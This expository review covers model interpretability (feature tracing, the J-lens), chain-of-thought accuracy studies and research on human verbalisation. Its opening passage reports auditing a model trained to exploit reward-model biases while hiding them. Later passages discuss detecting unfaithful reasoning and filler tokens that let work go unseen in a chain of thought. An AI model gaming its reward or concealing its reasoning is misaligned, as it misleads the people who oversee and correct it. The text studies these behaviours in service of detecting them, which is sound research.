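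Inspection could be most valuable when a model has learned to conceal something. The team also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so there was little point in asking it about them. One feature that represented the biases was active in all 100 short test conversations, whatever their subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. The model had picked up odd habits from this training, such as ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the features linked to the biases, the probability of the model starting such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

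In both cases the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Finding nothing would give little reassurance to an auditor who didn't know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

A trace can also support a model's explanation. The team described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and had Haiku name one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't contain the word, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to them. When the team suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. Haiku's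 written rationale also named preeclampsia, which matches the trace on that point.

### Why it is a poor answer for users

A doctor wants an explanation of the prediction for a particular patient, and inspecting the model often doesn't provide one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In another of their medical cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The question is sensible because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, but the researchers could not tell from the trace whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

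Inspecting neurons also requires training a transcoder, which takes considerable computation and effort, before anyone can trace an answer. A trained researcher then usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to confirm it by experiment. A bank that decides thousands of loan applications could not do this for each applicant.

The findings can also be hard to act on. A pruned trace often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. A loan officer needs to know which fact about an applicant to check, and an applicant needs to know what change would have reversed the decision, but neither can learn this from a list of active features. The preeclampsia diagram is easy to follow, but the researchers had chosen a textbook case, named the features by hand and left out most of the trace. They warn that the diagram should not lead anyone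 to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

Despite these objections, inspection can still be useful to developers and auditors, who can spend weeks on one model and then tell users how far to trust its explanations. Users mostly want answers in ordinary words, so they will probably need someone or something to translate the findings.

### Reading words from internal activity

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. Their technique, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer *ℓ* they compute an average:

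*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the list of numbers that the model holds for a token at layer *ℓ*, and *h*_final is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first list alters the second. Averaging it over 1,000 prompts filters out effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying *h*_ℓ by *J*_ℓ estimates what it contributes to the last layer. The model's own final step then turns that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which produces a ranked list of words.

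One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the technique, reproduces a small example on an open model.

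The J-lens can also show some of the steps in a model's arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its lists showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These are the results of each step in the right order, so the lists were more accurate than Haiku's account of how it added 36 + 59. But they don't show how the model got from 4 + 17 to 21. The lists would look the same whether it carried a 1 or estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit.

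In its basic form, the technique finds only concepts that are a single token, and the components it can read account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model nevertheless relies on this small part when it reports on itself or reasons flexibly, while much routine processing bypasses it.

Their clearest evidence comes from passages in Spanish and other languages. The researchers replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed questions about a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists during all these tasks, but it affected only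 some of them.

A similar experiment used line lengths. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were. The question put into reportable form information that the model had already used without being asked.

This may help to explain why a model gives a false account of how it adds. If it adds by a routine that bypasses the reportable part of its activity, it has no record of the routine to report when asked how it got the answer, so it describes the familiar method of carrying digits instead. This is a conjecture, and Gurnee and colleagues' evidence on numbers is ambiguous. Swaps between number words often failed, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the reportable part or because the J-lens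 reads them poorly.

### From word lists to sentences

A ranked list of words is not yet an explanation. Some researchers have trained a language model to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in sentences. Alexander Pan and colleagues did this in *LatentQA* (2024), and *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, extended the training to a wider range of tasks. A doctor could in principle ask such a system whether a patient's age had affected a model's diagnosis. But because the system is itself a language model, it may give a plausible answer based more on its own training than on the activity it is supposed to read.

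Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the J-lens more narrowly, to detect unfaithful reasoning. Their system, VERITAS, starts from pairs of chains of thought that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. It finds the words whose J-lens components best separate the two at each layer and each stage of the reasoning. A simple classifier then labels new chains of thought based on how strongly those components are active and how they change over the text.

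The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS scored 0.749 on the model Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, while the best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that judged only the written reasoning scored about 0.58 on Qwen3. Internal activity therefore seems to carry information about faithfulness that the text does not. But VERITAS still gets about a quarter of cases wrong, and it learns any mistakes in the labels it is trained on.

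### Testing a translation

A sentence about a model's internal activity can be checked against labels, as in VERITAS, but intervening on the activity tests it more directly. If the sentence is "the model is treating the animal as a spider", then changing that part of the activity to "ant" should change the answer to 6, and changing unrelated parts should not. The Spanish passages show that a concept can be present in the activity and have no effect on the task.

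Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the effect came from the part of the activity the J-lens reads. They divided each broader representation of an unstated middle step into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the readable part fixed, that rate fell to 6%.

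A trained translator needs another control, because it might infer the answer from clues about the prompt. Researchers could give a second system only the prompt and see whether it does equally well. They could also swap in activity from a different prompt, which should change the translator's answer. Finally, they could test the translator on models with a known secret, such as the one trained to exploit scoring biases, provided they don't give the translator the secret.

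The sum 36 + 59 would make a good test too, since researchers have already traced how Haiku computes it and checked much of the trace by experiment. A correct translation would mention an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5. It should also let a reader predict that Haiku will output 98 when the features for "ends in 6" are reversed. A translator that reported a carried 1 would only be repeating Haiku's own explanation.

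## Whether writing out reasoning makes answers more accurate

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition only after giving the answer, so the carried 1 in its explanation could not have helped it add. Steps that a model writes before its answer become part of its input. These steps make answers far more accurate on some kinds of problem, but make little difference or reduce accuracy on others.

### How written steps add computation

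A language model runs text through the same stack of layers for each new token, so it does roughly the same amount of computation whether that token completes a familiar phrase or answers a hard arithmetic problem. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it has only one pass through the layers to compute 408.

Haiku's method for 36 + 59, which combines an estimate with an exact last digit, would not make 17 × 24 easy. The last digit is easy to find, since 7 × 4 ends in 8, but the model would also need an estimate precise enough to rule out 398 and 418, and that takes most of the work of multiplying.

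A model that writes out its steps can do this instead:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 68
3. 340 + 68 = 408

Each line is much easier to work out than the whole problem. Once the model has written 340, it can use that number like any other part of the prompt. It can use a wrong number the same way, so if it writes that 17 × 4 is 78, it will probably answer 418.

Writing out reasoning also lets a model do more steps of computation that build on one another. Within one pass, a layer can use only the results of lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones, so a result computed in the top layer is unavailable to the layers below. If the model writes that result as a token, the token becomes input to the next pass, where every layer can use it. In a model with *L* layers, an immediate answer can draw on at most *L* layers of computation in a row, while an answer given after *n* written tokens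 can draw on up to about (*n* + 1) × *L*.

A single pass can still hold several steps, as the J-lens lists for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 showed, but long calculations run out of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can solve problems with a chain of thought that they cannot solve in one pass. (The proof rests on standard assumptions about computational complexity.)

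If chain of thought works this way, it should help a lot on problems with many dependent steps, and less on problems that require recalling a fact or making one overall judgement.

### From human explanations to reasoning models

Researchers have found several ways to get models to reason in writing. Newer models have far surpassed the scores below, but these scores show how much each method helped at the time.

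For the earliest of these methods, described in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall). They trained a language model to write similar explanations, which then helped a system choose the answers. The system beat the best previous result by 10%.

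*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes how Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in "scratchpads", mainly in tasks that involved computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then found that large models could write out their reasoning without extra training if the prompt included a few worked examples. One example works out, step by step, how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two more cans. With eight such examples, the score of Google's model PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from about 18% to 57%, the best result at the time.

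The model probably does not learn a general method from worked examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, a 2024 study, tested two leading models on puzzles about stacking blocks. The examples helped only when they were very specific to the type of puzzle, and the benefit shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave models no worked examples and only added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Those words raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this made chain of thought easy to use, since nobody had to write out example solutions any more.

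Because the choice of tokens is usually partly random, a model writes a different chain of thought each time. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), sampled many chains per question and took the most common answer:

answer = the *a* that maximises Σ 1[ *a*ᵢ = *a* ], for *i* = 1 to *m*

Here *m* is the number of chains, *a*ᵢ is the final answer of chain *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Wrong chains tend to produce many different answers, while right ones produce the same answer. With voting, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. But voting makes it less clear what the explanation is, because several chains with different steps may lead to the winning answer.

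In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own successful reasoning. The model wrote a chain of thought for each training question, and when it got one wrong, the researchers gave it the answer and had it write a chain that led there. They trained the model on the chains that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. The model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size.

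Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that earned rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training, its chains of thought grew much longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

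Majority voting, STaR and DeepSeek's reward all evaluate a chain of thought by its final answer. None of them checks whether the steps are sound or whether they describe how the model reached its answer. In STaR, the model wrote some of the training text to justify an answer it had already been given.

### Where chain of thought helps

After the early successes, many researchers expected chain of thought to help with almost any problem that takes reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested that belief against the published record and then in their own experiments. (They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025.)

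To review published results, they started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared it with answering directly on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts, the researchers used the best score for each approach. They left out majority voting and similar methods, which run the model many times.

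Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. The average across those three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9, compared with a rise from 56.1 to 56.8 on everything else. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point gain as a success. Chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount, for instance by combining answers to several prompts.

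Several apparent exceptions also involved calculation or logic. One spatial task, for example, mostly required counting steps. But a few did not, including a test of how well models state their confidence.

The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and the other told it to answer immediately. These are the average scores:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
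|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic, including formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as solving a murder mystery | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Some models gained a great deal on maths. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. The average gain would probably be higher without GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the researchers counted as mathematical. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so GPQA could hardly show an effect in this experiment.

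Training on human explanations had improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA in 2019, but chain of thought did not help most newer models. GPT-4o scored 87.3% without it and 86.5% with it, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 68.5%. The explanations presumably gave the 2019 system knowledge it lacked, whereas newer models may already have that knowledge when they answer directly.

Using a strict statistical test, the researchers also found gains too large to put down to chance in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset that covered knowledge, soft reasoning and common sense. Nearly half of those 59 came from two exam-style datasets, MMLU and MMLU Pro. Accuracy on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into parts, also improved fairly consistently. So chain of thought can help outside maths and logic, but it doesn't do so reliably.

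### The equals sign in MMLU

MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, so its overall score doesn't show which questions benefit from written reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that no feature they tried predicted this better than whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. An equals sign usually meant that the model was doing maths.

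The paper reports that questions involving an equals sign account for as much as 95% of MMLU's gain from chain of thought. That figure is near the top of a wide range across the 14 models. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for the older Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. Only about one question in ten involved an equals sign, so these questions typically contributed a disproportionate part of the gain.

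The pattern is much clearer on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where GPT-4o gained 17.7 points, 17.1 of them from questions with an equals sign. Subjects that don't sound mathematical can fit the pattern too. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.4% to 45.6% on business questions, many of which involve calculations. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 93% to 97% on MMLU's medical genetics questions, but that is a difference of only four answers out of 100.

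### Carrying out a plan

Sprague and colleagues also examined which part of solving a problem benefits from written reasoning. In one GSM8K question, Courtney says 48 people attended a concert, but she has overstated the number by 20%. Planning means turning this into the equation 48 = 1.2 × *n*, and execution means solving it to get 40.

To separate the two, they had models write a plan as a short Python program. The model then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or had a computer run it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K-Hard contains the same kind of problems as GSM8K, but with larger numbers.

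| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Written plan, then immediate answer | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Written plan, then written working | 78.7% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| Written plan, run by a computer | 80.3% | 57.9% |

A plan barely helped unless the model also wrote down the intermediate results. This fits the mechanism, since a plan contains no results for later steps to build on. The pattern was weaker in logic. On one deductive dataset, a plan alone raised the same model's accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%, and chain of thought raised it to 73.0%.

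When problems involved large numbers, running the plan on a computer was far more accurate than working through it in writing. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools. Chain of thought does have the advantage of working when no tool is available.

These findings give little reason to expect a model to diagnose patients more accurately just because it reasons before answering. Judging from a short description whether a patient has heart disease is closer to soft reasoning than to algebra, although calculating a drug dose does involve arithmetic. However, the experiments did not test diagnosis, and none of the 14 models was a reasoning model.

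### Telling a model to think step by step

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025), from the Wharton School, tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which shows how often a model is right and how consistent it is.

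Telling models without built-in reasoning to "think step by step" raised their average accuracy compared with telling them to answer directly. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant, and the largest was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Responses took 35% to 600% longer.

When models wrote out their reasoning, the number of questions they got right all 25 times often fell, by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average accuracy can still rise when this happens. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times. If reasoning changes these numbers to 23 and 15, the average improves, but the model no longer gets either one right every time. Someone who asks the easy question only once can then get a wrong answer, which would not have happened without the reasoning.

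The same instruction made little difference in reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse, and responses took 20% to 80% longer.

The 3% difference measures the effect of asking o3-mini and o4-mini to reason. Both models already reason before every answer, even when told to "answer directly", so measuring the value of the reasoning itself would require turning it off.

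The other models have a milder version of this problem. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models reason step by step without being asked, and that asking them to had little effect. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from comparisons with a prompt that forbids step-by-step reasoning.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Some newer models have a switch that turns their long reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this switch on two sets of questions. One contains simple questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The other contains hard puzzles in areas such as logic, graphs and geometry, and problems from two maths competitions.

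| Model | Simple, thinking off | Simple, thinking on | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

These gains on hard questions are much larger than the 3% in the Wharton test. Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on even beat the larger Qwen3-235B with thinking off. But the researchers selected the puzzles to produce that result, keeping only the 11 of 100 types on which the small thinking model beat the large non-thinking one by more than 10 points. The table is good evidence that some tasks need long reasoning, but it doesn't measure how common those tasks are.

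The models still reasoned in writing with thinking turned off. They wrote about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per hard question, compared with 12,000 to 14,000 with thinking on. So for hard questions, the table mostly compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

On simple questions, the three Qwen3 models used more than 1,500 thinking tokens to gain between one and five points. They had little room to improve because the researchers had kept only questions that another model answered correctly in all eight attempts.

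Every type of hard puzzle in this set has definite rules, much like the tasks on which Sprague and colleagues found the largest gains. It is less clear whether writing out reasoning helps with questions about other people's minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of whether a model can work out what people believe, want or feel. HiToM, the most demanding, has questions about what one character thinks another believes, up to four levels deep.

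| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Gong and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's o3. Its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. They conclude that long deliberation harms this kind of social reasoning.

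Part of the harm may come from the experimental set-up. Where they could, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, which could cut off a long chain of thought before it reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length at which such a limit would cut off English text. In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, and its score on HiToM rose to 70.6%. The increase could mean that further thinking does damage, or only that a model scores better when its response isn't cut off before the answer.

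Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven effects on much simpler tasks in *SyntaxBench*. Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string of letters was a palindrome 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on the easier tasks. People also do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words, though the reasons may differ.

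### Reaching the right answer and leaving it

Long reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a right answer it has already reached. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens, mainly in models that answer questions about images. They split each chain of thought into steps at the line breaks. After every step they inserted a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which makes the model answer immediately. This showed when the model first had the right answer and whether it kept it.

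They call it "verbose" overthinking when a model goes on reasoning after the first right answer and still ends up right, and "harmful" overthinking when it ends up wrong. The rate of harmful overthinking over a set of questions is

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ some partial chain gives the right answer, but the full chain does not ]

where *N* is the number of questions. One model, MM-Eureka, answered 76.4% of the questions in a dataset called VMCBench correctly, but it had the right answer at some point on 86.0%, so *H* was 9.6%. Averaged over models and datasets, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points.

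No user could get that gain, because knowing when to stop requires knowing the right answer. The researchers also tried ways of stopping early that don't need the answer, which cut up to half of the verbose overthinking but did not reduce the harmful kind.

Some of the "right answers" along the way may have been lucky guesses. MM-Eureka wrote about 20 steps per question on VMCBench, so it had about 20 chances to pick the right option. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking more often on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This supports their reply, although the questions without options may also be harder. Of the 4,842 harmful chains they sorted by type of error, most went wrong through faulty logic or misread images, and few through arithmetic. They also report harmful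 overthinking in language-only models.

A longer explanation therefore doesn't mean the answer is more reliable. A reasoning trace may also contain the right answer partway through and still end with a wrong one.

### Does the content of the steps matter?

Written steps could help because of the information in them, or just because they give the model more tokens to compute with. Researchers have tested this by replacing the steps with filler. When Wei and colleagues had PaLM write dots instead of equations, it was about as accurate as with no reasoning. Writing the reasoning after the answer also barely improved its accuracy. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots and again found no improvement.

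Extra tokens can help in principle. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With filler tokens (dots), the models solved cases they could not solve without them. The dots suit this task because they add room to check many triples in parallel. But they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, so they don't lengthen the sequence of dependent steps. The models also needed special training before they could use the dots.

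Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in December 2025 that recent models can use filler without such training. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from about 45% to about 51% on a set of maths problems that it had to answer without written reasoning. Chain of thought typically adds far more in maths. A capable model can therefore make progress on a problem while writing text that explains nothing, so a chain of thought may not show all the work behind an answer.

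Experiments that put wrong steps in the prompt are harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Boshi Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested worked examples with invalid reasoning and found that models kept more than 80% of the performance they had with valid examples. But the models' own steps for new questions were generally coherent. The result suggests that examples mainly show a model what format to use, which would also explain why "Let's think step by step" can replace them.

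In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, giving them a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. In one version, they paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant steps did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. So intermediate text can improve a model's answers without being a valid derivation of them. However, these were small models trained from scratch on one task, and a large model trained on human writing may use its steps differently.

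For large models, the more direct test is to change the steps while the model is using them. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a chain of thought and let the model continue from there. The final answer often changed on some tasks but rarely on others. How much the answer depends on the content of the steps therefore varies, and a reader can't judge this from the text.

A model can also write a correct step and then fail to act on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source backed its claim with a statistic that was impossibly precise for the sample size. Claude Opus 4.5 spotted this flaw every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion about customer retention, it questioned the statistic in its reasoning in only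 15% of cases, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway. A general instruction to think carefully had no meaningful effect. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the source's interval "suspicious" and "unrealistically precise" but still answered 52% to 55%, close to that source's figure of 49% and far from the other sources' figure of about 82%.

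## Psychological studies of thinking aloud

People, too, solve some problems better and others worse when they put their thoughts into words. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and have also studied whether the reasons people give for their choices are true. Both lines of research suggest predictions about language models, which researchers have begun to test.

### Students who explain things to themselves

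In psychology, "self-explanation" usually means explaining study material to oneself, not giving reasons for one's own decision. In *Self explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), eight students read a college textbook chapter on Newtonian dynamics, talked aloud while studying worked examples of mechanics problems, and then solved problems without feedback. Those who did well on the problems had explained more to themselves while studying. This might only mean that good students explain more, and the sample was very small.

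In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues tested whether explaining a text to oneself causes people to learn more from it. Eighth-grade students read a passage about the human circulatory system. Some explained each sentence to themselves as they went, while others read the passage twice. The students who explained the passage learned more.

Many similar experiments followed. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 results from 64 research reports in which some learners received prompts to explain. They expressed each result as an effect size, which is roughly

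*g* = (average score with prompts − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The average was 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student who received prompts would do better than about 71% of the comparison group.

The benefit varied with the task and the prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's summary of the meta-analysis, *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), reports an effect of 0.79 when students studied a text and 0.48 when they solved problems. Prompts to conceptualise the material had about twice the effect of prompts to justify something (0.87 against 0.42). These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than the prompt could explain the gap. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, but much less evidence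 that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms.

A student who explains a text still knows more the next day, but a chain of thought leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model is no better at the next problem in a new conversation. STaR is a closer parallel because it trained a model on its own successful reasoning. The students were also explaining material that was already correct, whereas a model has to produce the solution itself. The research on students is therefore a weaker reason to expect chain of thought to help than the extra computation that written steps provide.

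### When putting it into words does harm

Psychologists have also found tasks on which people do worse when they verbalise. One involves artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of letters. The rules are set out in a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. The letters along any path from the start to the finish form a valid string. In a very simple invented grammar, every string starts with T, continues with any number of Ps and ends in X or VS, so TPPX is valid but TPXP is not. The grammars in real experiments have more branches and loops.

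After studying a list of valid strings, people can tell new valid strings from invalid ones, but they can't say how they do it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* that some experiments found people did worse when told to look for rules or to put their thinking into words, though other experiments did not find this.

In the best-known example of harm from putting thoughts into words, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery in 1990. After 20 minutes of unrelated activity, some participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the others did another task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight similar faces. Of those who had written a description, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect *verbal overshadowing*.

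Later studies suggested that the effect was much smaller, so many laboratories repeated the experiment using a preregistered plan. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described the robber immediately after the video were 4% less likely to identify him. When they described him 20 minutes later, as in the original experiment, they were 16% less likely. In a commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler called this "unequivocal support" for verbal overshadowing. The results do support it, but the effect was smaller than in the original experiment and nearly disappeared when people described the robber immediately.

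*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* describes two explanations Schooler proposed for why describing a face can make it harder to recognise. The first is that a description of a face is always imprecise, and the memory of the description interferes with the memory of the face. The second is that describing a face makes people attend to separate details, while recognising it depends on seeing it as a whole.

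The third kind of task involves a rule that mostly works. In 2013 Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn which of two categories each item belonged to. An obvious rule gave the right answer for most items. People asked to explain the categories learned more slowly and made more mistakes, because they kept looking for a general rule when memorising the items would have worked better.

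### Six tasks for people and models

Liu, Lombrozo and colleagues tested whether chain of thought makes language models do worse on tasks where verbal thinking or deliberation had made people do worse. They chose six such tasks and gave much larger versions of them to models with and without chain of thought. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

| Task for the models | When people did worse | Effect of chain of thought |
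|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits the same grammar as 15 examples | When they verbalised | Large losses in several models |
| Find the same person among five photos | After describing the face | Lower scores in all six models |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, where an obvious rule has exceptions | When they explained the labels | Learning took two to four times as many passes |
| Judge whether two statements can both be true | After explaining how they could be | Large gains in two models, small losses in two others |
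| Estimate how full a glass must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as another's | When they reasoned in words instead of imagining the tilt | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features | When they deliberated instead of doing a distracting task | Mostly gains |

For the grammar task, the researchers generated 100 grammars and asked 44 questions about each. Half of the test strings were valid and the other half each had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%.

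| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o lost most of its advantage over guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse, though with either prompt it scored below Claude 3 Opus's direct answers. Three other Llama models, all smaller or older, lost about two points each, but their direct answers were fairly close to chance.

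The largest gap on the grammar task is 36.3 points, between 57.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 94.0% for GPT-4o on a subset of 440 questions. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o's direct answers as the baseline, and some of the gap may come from other differences between the models. GPT-4o's own scores give a better comparison. On a 440-question subset, it scored 94.0% when answering directly and 62.5% with chain of thought, a loss of 31.5 points.

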